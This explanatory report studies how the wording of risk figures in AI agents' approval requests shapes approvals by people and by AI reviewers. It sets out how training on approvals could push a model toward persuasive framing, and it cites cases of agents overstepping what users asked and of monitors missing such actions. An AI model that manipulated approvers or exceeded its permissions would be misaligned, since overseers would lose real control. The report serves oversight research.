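Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high when the biased system told them to as when it did not. If 30% would have called without the recommendation, about 55% would call with it. For non-experts, the odds ratio was 3.82. When the same system only flagged a risk of violence, the ratios were 0.87 and 0.99, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The system's racial and religious bias therefore carried over into people's decisions when it told them to call the police, but not when it only flagged a risk.

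However, description also weakened good advice. With the unbiased system, instructions multiplied the odds by 2.74 for clinicians and 2.87 for the others, while flags multiplied them by 1.57 and 1.18, and the last figure was not statistically significant. If approvers react in the same way, replacing "I recommend running this script" with a description of the script could lower the rates of both unsafe and legitimate approvals.

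The two styles differ in content, so this is not a framing effect. "Call the police" includes a judgment about how much risk justifies calling them, which a flag leaves to the reader. The same difference exists between "this update is worth running" and "this update has a 2 in 1,000 chance of destroying the records".

Reliance on an AI may also depend on how people see their task. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, had 400 people search for the best setting of two dials, first alone and then with an AI controlling one of them. Half tried to gain points and half tried to lose as few as possible. Some people, particularly those avoiding losses, relied on the AI too much and got worse results. The gain or loss wording described the task, not the AI's output, so a neutral approval request wouldn't remove this influence.

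### How people read a model's confidence

Most language model answers don't include a confidence percentage, so readers judge from the prose how much to trust them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers do this. Across the main experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

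People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations increased people's confidence in the answers even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. An agent could therefore make a request more convincing by adding sentences, without saying anything false or changing the risk figure.

Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. They distinguish the calibration gap, which is the difference in how closely human and model confidence match the true accuracy, from the discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well people and the model separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination matters most to an approver. If 60% of an agent's scripts work and its user gives every script a 60% chance, the estimates are calibrated but don't show which scripts to refuse.

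Both gaps narrowed when the explanation opened with words that matched the model's internal confidence, so that a low-confidence answer sounded uncertain. The size of the original gaps is harder to generalize. The researchers picked questions with a wide spread of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, which left more room than usual for overestimation. All three models are also several generations old.

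*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites later experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy as well as their trust. The benefit depends on the expressions being reliable, and where they appear also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that attached uncertainty information to individual tokens (words or pieces of words), to the relations stated in an answer, or to the whole answer.

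Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect its errors. Marking it on relations did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the AI's account of its own uncertainty as a substitute for checking. An approver who sees "98% confident" beside a command might likewise skip reading the command. Citations can have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that they can raise trust even when they only weakly support an answer.

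### When the model supplies the number

When an agent writes "2 in 1,000", the figure may come from records of similar updates, or the model may have generated it as it generates any other text. In either case, researchers can test calibration by collecting many requests with the same stated risk and counting how often the harm occurs.

Checking an AI's risk estimates against outcomes takes a long time when the harm is rare. Suppose an agent reports a 2 in 1,000 risk of destroying records for each of 1,000 independent database updates. If the figure is right, there is a 0.998^1000 = 13.5% chance that none of the updates destroys any records. If the true risk is ten times lower, that chance is 82%. So 1,000 updates without a loss can't rule out either figure. If the true risk were 1 in 100, the outcomes would show that the agent had seriously underestimated it, but only after about ten updates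 had destroyed records.

Testing a model on questions gives faster feedback, but only about its mistakes, not about harm. Steyvers and colleagues cite studies in which the probabilities that models assigned to multiple-choice answers were reasonably close to how often those answers were correct. They also cite evidence that asking a model for its confidence gives less accurate results than reading the probabilities directly from it. Those studies are from 2024 or earlier.

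Wording can affect the probabilities a model gives as well as how approvers react to them. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on problems that described the same consequences as gains or as losses. In one version, Jev favored the certain option over the risky one in all 1,000 responses, whatever the wording. But describing the consequences as losses lowered the probability it assigned to the risky option by 14 percentage points when the certain option came first, and by 7 points when the risky option came first.

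A test that recorded only Jev's choices would have missed this shift. Jev's probabilities were about which option to choose, so they don't show that estimates of harm shift by the same amount. If those estimates do shift, an agent that asks itself "How likely are the records to survive?" could estimate a different risk from one that asks "How likely is this to destroy the records?" A screen that always printed the result as "X in 1,000 destroy the records" would make every request look consistent without correcting the estimate.

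### When the model chooses the words

An agent's summary of an accurate source, such as a test report, may still change the tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labeled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases, an unweighted average across the four models and the two kinds of text.

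Three of the models each changed the label of 14.5% to 16% of product reviews, while the small model Phi-3-mini changed 34.5%. For news interviews, the range was 21.9% to 26.2%. Most changes were to or from neutral, and no model turned more than 2.2% of either set from negative to positive. The change most relevant to an approver is from negative to neutral, which happened in 8.9% to 13.1% of the interview summaries. An agent that did this might read that a script "deletes old backups without checking them" and report that the script "manages backups".

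These were small or older models, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. The labels also measure sentiment, not framing in the strict sense. A summary could replace "from 1 to 2 in 1,000" with "doubles the risk", dropping the baseline, and still keep its negative label. One remedy that Alessa and colleagues tested made words with negative associations less likely to appear, to reduce changes of tone. In an approval request, it could replace an accurate "destroy" with a milder word.

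*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a model's language leads people to make worse decisions. The paper uses "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where people do worse with the model's wording than a rational reader would do with the same information. Its opening example compares "70% of patients improve" with "30% of patients experience adverse effects". A patient can improve and also have an adverse effect, so the two statements report different facts, and the example shows how easily rewording a claim can change its meaning.

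In one experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an AI-written analysis and could then change their answers. The share of correct answers rose from 45.7% to 57.5% over 939 trials. But averaged across eight models, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of trials. The rate ranged from zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% with a small open model.

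Some of these people had believed a wrong analysis, but in 19 trials people switched to a wrong answer after reading an analysis that reached the right one. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax was hearing well, but reported being inclined to change the answer because the AI had raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, which may be right, but the analysis also gave the reader something new to consider. The experiment didn't present the same facts in different words, so it can't separate the influence of wording from that of content.

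To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues had eight models write texts from the same pool of facts. Another language model then played two readers of each text, one rational and one with human biases. The two readers chose different answers for only about 1% of the texts by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for 8.6% to 16% of the texts by three small models. However, the simulated rational reader answered 94% of questions correctly from the Gemini texts and 75% from those of one small model. It should have done about equally well with all the texts if they contained the same information, so the small models probably lost or garbled some facts. This again makes the effect of wording hard to separate from that of content.

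### Does training on approval favor persuasive wording?

A model could come to choose favorable wording without anyone planning it. The argument has three premises:

1. The model chooses how to word its approval requests.
2. Its training rewards it when people approve.
3. Some accurate wordings win approval more often than others.

If all three hold, training will make the more successful wordings more common, whether or not they lead to better decisions. This only requires training to strengthen whatever came before a reward. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone or to represent what approvers believe.

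A small advantage can be enough. Many training methods maximize the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the model's original behavior. Let r_A and r_B be the approval rates for wordings A and B, and let β be the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for each approval and the standard form of penalty, the best result for the training process is

new odds of A against B = original odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

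Suppose the model initially uses wordings A and B equally often, and people approve 73% of requests with A and 70% with B. After training, the model uses A 57% of the time if β = 0.1 and 95% of the time if β = 0.01. An experiment with 100 people would probably miss a three-point difference in approval, but training on many requests could still make the model use A more often.

The first premise holds for only some systems. Claude Code's model writes the description that appears beside its command, and the summaries studied by Alessa and colleagues suggest that models change a text's tone even when nobody asks them to. The premise doesn't hold for wording that comes from a fixed template, although the model may still supply the number.

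Training can indirectly reward an agent for getting its actions approved, even if the developer never uses approvers' decisions in training. In preference training, a model learns to produce the answers that judges prefer from pairs of alternatives, which is different from learning to get an action approved. But if training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and a refusal prevents it from finishing, then wording that avoids refusals earns more reward even though nobody rates the requests.

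Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence on preference training. For each of four families of open models, they compared a version trained to imitate good answers with one that also had preference training. They measured how far the biased simulated reader fell behind the rational one.

| Model family | After imitation training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
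| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.7 points | 0.8 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 10.5 points | 5.2 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |

The gap shrank after preference training in three model families and grew in one. It should have grown in all of them if preference training always pushed models toward wording that exploits human biases. The result is only weak evidence against this simple version of the argument, because the readers were simulated, the models chose the facts as well as the wording, and the texts were medical analyses, not requests for permission.

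The third premise is weakest for the wordings researchers have studied most. Neither Vicente and Matute nor Sánchez Olszewski found a significant difference between the effects of positive and negative descriptions of the same AI figure. The evidence is stronger for other features, such as longer explanations, instructions instead of descriptions and, in the medical experiments, relative figures for benefits. Training could also favor wordings that aren't equivalent. If "998 in 1,000 leave the records intact" won no extra approvals but two more sentences of explanation did, the model would learn to add the extra sentences.

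Training for honesty could work against this pressure, depending on what it rewards. A grader that subtracts points for false statements would give "Two in 1,000 destroy the records" and "998 in 1,000 leave them intact" the same score, because both are true. The difference r_A − r_B would not change, so training would still favor the wording that wins more approvals. To remove this incentive, the grader would have to penalize the more persuasive wording by at least as much as it gains from the extra approvals, and someone would have to decide which accurate wordings deserve a penalty.

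Honesty training can help more with the number itself, because a scoring rule can reward calibrated probabilities. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalizes a forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is p and the model states q, the average penalty is (q − p)² above the minimum, so the model scores best by stating the true risk.

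For rare harms, though, the Brier score's penalty for understating risk is tiny. Stating 2 in 10,000 when the truth is 2 in 1,000 adds only 0.0018², or about 0.000003. If the lower figure raised the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the gain of 0.001 would be about 300 times the penalty. A logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasters when events they called nearly impossible occur, adds about 0.003 for the same understatement. If approvals and honesty were weighted equally, only the logarithmic penalty would outweigh the gain.

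A developer could also reward correct decisions instead of approvals, giving the model a point whenever an approver allows a legitimate request or refuses an unsafe one. This fails when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, and a reassuring phrase raises both the legitimate and the unsafe approval rate by three percentage points. Per 1,000 requests, approvers then make about 28 more correct decisions on legitimate requests and two more mistakes on unsafe ones. The model therefore gains reward by using the phrase unless the developer counts each unsafe approval as more than 13 times as bad as a needless refusal.

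## How people decide on AI agents' requests

An agent's potential gain from persuasive wording depends on whether approvers read its requests. Many users of coding agents seem to stop reading them closely. So far, researchers have learned more about whether approvers pay attention to AI requests than about how the wording affects their decisions.

### Approving by habit

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take single actions but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because users may reject a plan when they see no danger but prefer another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people think more about plans than about single actions.

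Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to see whether people catch dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached their fiftieth request, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic published these results to explain why an automated check would replace most requests, so it had an interest in showing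 that people miss a lot.

Even with those reservations, the numbers limit what better wording could achieve. Let r be the share of approvers who read a dangerous request, and s the share of those readers who refuse it. If nobody refuses without reading, then

unsafe approval rate = 1 − r × s.

Wording can change how people respond to a request they read, but it has little effect on whether they read it if the wording sits inside a box they have stopped reading. If every tester who read the dangerous command refused it, only 17% of testers read it early in a session and 5% later, and no rewording could have brought the unsafe approval rate below 83% early or 95% later. Some testers may instead have read the command without understanding it, in which case a clearer description would have helped them. The experiment can't separate these testers from those who didn't read the command.

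Many users no longer receive some approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking them, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* illustrates the consequences. User review was a factor in 105 of its 290 reports, and the researchers found that the action had been approved automatically in 80 of those.

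### Habit or justified trust

People might approve more over time because they have stopped paying attention or because the agent has earned their trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart using 11,429 reviews of AI-written code on GitHub by 400 reviewers, who had each assessed at least ten proposed changes. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

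Yu and colleagues think habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, fits this pattern better than justified trust does. The comments are weak evidence of habituation, because reviewers also write fewer comments when they find less to object to. Better code would produce both trends, and all four main agents received updates during the period. The study has no measure of code quality that could distinguish habituation from justified trust.

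A planted command avoids this problem because it is dangerous no matter how reliable the agent has been. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors for this reason, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.

Inattention can be sensible, though. If reading a request properly takes 15 seconds and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, an approver has to read for about 42 hours to find a dangerous one. The reading is worthwhile if the worst outcome is the loss of a customer database, but not if it is a lost draft.

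Software practitioners' accounts fit this picture of selective attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about approval requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These self-reports probably understate how often people approve requests without reading them carefully.

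In the survey, about 77% of respondents said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These shortcuts are reasonable, but they depend partly on wording. A request to "tidy up the old backups" might not get the closer look that "delete the old backups" would. About a quarter said they focus on the command or title, so its wording may affect them more than any risk figure further down. Wang and colleagues found that most approval requests in production show only the raw command on a single line, which means most approvers have never had a risk figure to read.

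### Discrimination and caution on four screens

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers when they have more information and more reason to examine the request. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each answered 12 requests, six of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens. The plain screen gave a short description of the action. The details screen added specifics such as the exact file and recipient. The log screen also included the user's original instructions and a chronological record of what the agent had done. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log screen, but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do, such as that it would send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.

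| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Discrimination (d′) | Leniency | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

Both approval rates fell as the screens became fuller, so approvers became more cautious. Signal detection theory can show whether they also became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The theory assumes that each request gives the approver an impression of how safe it is. Impressions of safe requests follow one bell curve, and impressions of unsafe requests follow another with the same spread but a lower center. The approver allows every request that seems safer than some threshold.

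Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two centers in standard deviations:

d′ = z(legitimate approval rate) − z(unsafe approval rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An approver who can't tell the two kinds of request apart has a d′ of 0, whether they allow 10% or 90% of all requests. The d′ is 1.383 − 0.126 = 1.26 for the plain screen and 1.073 − (−0.701) = 1.77 for the consequence screen.

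Leniency in the table is the average of the same two z values. It is 0 when approvers wrongly allow unsafe requests as often as they wrongly refuse legitimate ones, and it rises as they lower their threshold for approval. Leniency fell from 0.75 on the plain screen to 0.19 on the consequence screen.

The model also estimates the effect of each change alone. If approvers had only become more cautious, the approval rate for unsafe requests would have fallen from 55% to 33%, but the rate for legitimate requests would have dropped to 79%. If they had only become better at discriminating between unsafe and legitimate requests, the unsafe rate would have fallen to 45% and the legitimate rate would have risen to 95%. Greater caution accounts for more of the fall in unsafe approvals, while better discrimination prevented most of the refusals of legitimate requests that the added caution would have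 caused.

The gain in discrimination is also less certain than the drop in leniency. The increase in d′ was 0.52, with a rough 95% interval of about 0 to 1.1, while the interval for the drop in leniency is about 0.3 to 0.8. Both intervals treat all the decisions as independent, but each person made 12 of them, so the true intervals are wider.

The log and consequence screens give the same facts, so comparing them is the most relevant test of wording. Approvers allowed 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence statement. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence statement reduced approvals of unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so rearranging the facts may have helped a good deal or not at all. When violations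 depended on a chain of several earlier steps, approvers allowed 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

Whether the consequence screen is better than the plain one depends on how many requests are unsafe. If 70 in 1,000 are, then at these rates approvers using the consequence screen would stop about 22 more unsafe actions and refuse about 54 more legitimate ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe approval is more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. If only 10 in 1,000 are unsafe, an unsafe approval has to be about 19 times as bad. Approvers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably also be more lenient than these volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe.

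### The same request in a different setting

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

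Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask", so the rules settled little. When the assistant asked, the people who had written rules allowed 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything.

The two percentages don't cover quite the same actions, because a "never" rule blocked some requests before anyone saw them. If automatic outcomes are included, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in the rule-writing group, which is still 20 percentage points more. Yan recruited some of that group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the people who were randomly assigned.

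Nobody knows why the rules backfired. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt the matter was under control. Wording can't explain it, because both groups read identical descriptions of each action. The 26-point gap between their answers is as large as the framing effect in the lung cancer experiment. A company that perfected the wording of its requests but ignored how they reach the approver could easily miss the bigger influence on approval decisions.

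Most of these actions were less dangerous than the command in Anthropic's test. Yan counts a $12 insurance policy as overreach because the task didn't call for it, but a real user might have been glad to have it.

### An experiment that would isolate wording

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether an AI agent's request to a person uses relative or absolute risk, or success or failure wording. Yan lists variations in the wording of actions as future work. Sánchez Olszewski's recruiters saw success and failure wordings, but these described job applicants, and the AI was not asking permission to act.

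A suitable experiment could use the database updates. Participants would approve an agent's actions for an imaginary company and receive a bonus that depends on the company's results, so that the expected-loss rule gives the right answer. Every request would show the same command, saving and possible loss. Each participant would read the risks in one of three wordings, chosen at random:

- "A careful update destroys the records 1 time in 1,000, and a fast one 2 times in 1,000."
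- "A careful update leaves the records intact 999 times in 1,000, and a fast one 998 times in 1,000."
- "A careful update destroys the records 1 time in 1,000. Working fast doubles that risk."

These wordings are equivalent, so a difference between the groups would be a framing effect. Another group could read only "working fast doubles the risk", to measure the effect of leaving out the baseline. Telling all participants that the wording comes from a fixed template would remove any reason to read meaning into the choice of words.

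The risks and savings would have to vary, so that some updates are worth allowing and others are not. The experimenters could then calculate discrimination and leniency. If a wording only made people refuse more often, it would show up as a change in leniency.

The experiment would need many decisions. Suppose one wording leads to an approval rate of 90% and another to 85%. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent decisions in each group is

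n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, which raises the number of decisions needed. If each participant makes 12 decisions with a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group needs about 2.1 times as many, or 1,430 decisions from roughly 120 people. Hossain and colleagues had 120 decisions on legitimate requests per screen. Even if those were independent, a test of that size could reliably detect only a fall of about 13 points or more from 90%.

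Inattention raises the required sample size further. If the wording lowers approval by 5 points among people who read it, but only a third of approvers do, the average effect is about 1.7 points, and detecting it takes about 5,500 independent decisions per group. The experimenters should check who read the request, for instance by asking for the risk figure afterwards. Without this check, a null result could mean that wording makes no difference or that people didn't read the request. Placing some of the requests after the fiftieth would show whether any effect persists once people are used to them.

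### The case for an automated check

If people don't read routine requests, a company could stop sending them. Anthropic compared its testers with Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a language model reviews each action in the user's place. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its success did not decline as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had allowed. The testers stopped only six that it let through, so adding their review would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point, and 110 commands would still have gotten through.

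Frequent requests can also make people worse at handling the ones that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires, rather than data from real reviewers, to show that sending a person more requests can make a system less safe. The testers' figures illustrate how. Suppose a session contains 100 actions, with one dangerous action in each half, and the approver stops 17% of dangerous actions in the first half and 5% in the second. An approver who sees every action stops an average of 0.22 dangerous ones. If a filter passes on only 20 requests, including 80% of the dangerous ones, the other 20% of dangerous actions run without review, but the approver sees an average of 1.6 dangerous actions while still fresh and stops 0.27 of them.

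Trębacz and colleagues make a related argument for OpenAI's automatic reviewer. They argue that users who tire of approving requests switch to a mode without restrictions, or write rules so broad that they have the same effect. With the automatic reviewer, sessions at OpenAI stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, however, which made them a fairly easy test for a program. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a version of the check built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

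Those two rates give a discrimination of about 3.6, and the rates for OpenAI's reviewer give about 3.7. Both are twice the best result in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The comparison makes the programs look better than they are, because most ordinary actions are easy to recognize as harmless. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

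Results from real use agree with the test results but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in the kind of work they did.

All this makes a good case for automating routine approvals, where the realistic alternative is a person who approves requests without reading them. The case is much weaker for rare, important decisions that someone will examine. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security and can't be relied on to catch a model that hides its intentions.

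The Claude Code check also removes the problem of wording, because it receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's descriptions. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that it cannot lead the check to a bad decision. When the developers included the agent's messages and the output of its commands, the check performed worse on cases in which the agent had overstepped.

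### Framing effects in AI reviewers

An AI reviewer that does receive a description of the risk may respond to its wording, as people do. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models for advice on 240 high-stakes decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Some prompts gave the chance of success (such as 60%) and others the equivalent chance of failure (40%).

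The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%. Randomness explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating a prompt word for word changed the answer in about 7% of comparisons, while rewording it changed the answer in 34%.

Models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" when a model read the chance of success to "no" when it read the chance of failure. The next most common was from "yes" to "uncertain". If a company has its AI reviewer pass uncertain cases to a person, the wording could therefore determine which requests a person sees. An agent that reported success rates instead of failure rates would get some actions approved automatically that would otherwise have gone to a person.

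Approval requests usually involve much smaller risks than these prompts, in which the chance of success was never above 80%. Failure wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a scale from 1 to 5 when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. If that trend continues, the wording would have little effect on a request with a 99.8% chance of success, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such cases.

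The effects are larger when models choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, as in the disease problem. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found that six models, most of them older, chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the problem described losses than when it described gains. The average difference for people in Kühberger's meta-analysis of such problems was 22 points.

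The gap shrank in all six models when they could first read two short cards with more information about the options. This result may overstate the benefit of context, because most of the cards favored the sure option and the prompt's format also changed. More context didn't always help. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 66 points with four cards, compared with 60 points with none.

Under loss wording, the decision model Jev gave the risky option a lower probability in one problem but a higher one in the original disease problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports that in the disease problem, the probability Jev assigned to the gamble was 34 percentage points higher when the outcomes were described as deaths, although its choice of the sure program fell only from 100% to 97% of responses. Such shifts could change decisions at a company that allows actions only above a fixed probability, and the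 company couldn't correct for them by always adjusting in the same direction.

Some changes of wording have little or no effect on AI decision makers. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one AI agent asked another for a share of some money in a message about either a single person in need or a group. The deciding agent gave away 19.8% of the money when the message was about one person and 22.0% when it was about a group, and the results rule out all but a small effect. The messages differed in emphasis and stated no probabilities, so they are only indirectly relevant to risk figures.

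When Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the variation between repeated runs. When the models were instead told to work out both probabilities themselves and ignore the wording, 22.8% of answers still changed.

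## Presentation rules for approval screens

When Zhang and colleagues gave AI models both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the framing effect nearly disappeared. A company could require its approval screens to show both. People who write treatment guides for patients have followed a similar rule since 2005, along with several others that are relevant to approval requests.

### Rules that medicine already has

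Patient decision aids are leaflets, websites and other tools that set out the options for someone choosing a treatment. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards began as a checklist, IPDAS (2005), which 122 people from 14 countries helped to agree on. According to the checklist, a good decision aid gives both survival and death rates, states the group of people and the period each figure covers, and compares options using the same denominator, period and scale.

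The latest revision keeps most of these criteria but treats them as optional. *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) reports the votes of 202 people from 26 countries. Presenting the options in a balanced way is essential, but using both positive and negative wording, common denominators, and numbers instead of words is only desirable. The revision also moved the description of uncertainty from essential to desirable, and a proposed criterion on evaluative labels, such as "high", failed. The voting drew on reviews of the evidence, but a vote supports a rule less strongly than an experiment in which the rule improved decisions.

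*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline for reporting randomized medical trials, recommends reporting both the relative and the absolute effect for any yes-or-no outcome, because neither gives a complete picture alone. In one of its examples, 31.9% of premature babies treated early died or still needed oxygen, compared with 38.2% of those treated later and selectively. The relative risk is 0.84, and the absolute difference is 6.3 percentage points.

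The US Food and Drug Administration's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023) advises companies that advertise drugs to the public. Under this guidance, an advertisement claiming that a drug cuts strokes by 50% should add, with equal prominence, that 1% of treated patients had a stroke compared with 2% of the others. If 2% of trial patients were hospitalized for bleeding, the company shouldn't write "only 2%", because "only" could make a serious harm seem unimportant.

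Under the code of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI, 2024), companies may not mention a relative risk without the absolute risk, but they may give the absolute risk alone. They also may not use the word "safe" without qualification, or comparisons such as "better" without naming the alternative. In Canada, PAAB's advertising code also requires the absolute effect beside a relative one, and it forbids companies to emphasize the relative figure with larger type.

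| Document | Applies to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* | Reports of randomized trials | Recommendation |
| Stacey and colleagues | Patient decision aids | Voluntary standard |
| FDA | US drug advertising to the public | Recommendation; the underlying law requires truthful, balanced advertising |
| ABPI | UK promotion of medicines | Condition of membership in the trade association, not law |

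Most non-member companies also agree to comply with the British association's code, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *ABPI Code 2024 & the PMCPA Constitution and Procedure*.

Researchers often ignore the recommendation that they report both relative and absolute effects. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that only 8% of the trial reports it reviewed gave both with confidence intervals, and *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites a range of 8% to 20% across several reviews. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013), in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, cite an analysis of leading medical journals in which 68% of articles left absolute risks out of the abstract, and about half of those left them out of the rest of the article too. Alonso-Coello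 and colleagues also planned to count how often reviews used "mismatched framing", which means reporting benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms, as an AI agent seeking approval might.

Software can enforce reporting rules more strictly than journal editors can, because a program can withhold an approval request from the screen until every required field contains a figure or the word "unknown".

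There is much less evidence on whether such rules improve decisions. Caton, Aird and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, describe a randomized trial with 470 kidney patients. Those who used a decision aid with absolute and relative risks of death learned more about these risks than those who received standard education, but the groups did not differ significantly in treatment preference or in how conflicted they felt about the choice. The aid may still have helped, because better-informed patients can change their minds in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged. The FDA is also unsure how people read numbers. In a notice about a planned study, quoted in AgencyIQ's *FDA makes significant qualitative changes in its final guidance on quantitative information*, the agency said it is "not fully understood" how consumers will interpret specific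 claims.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not prescribe how to word risks. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop the system.

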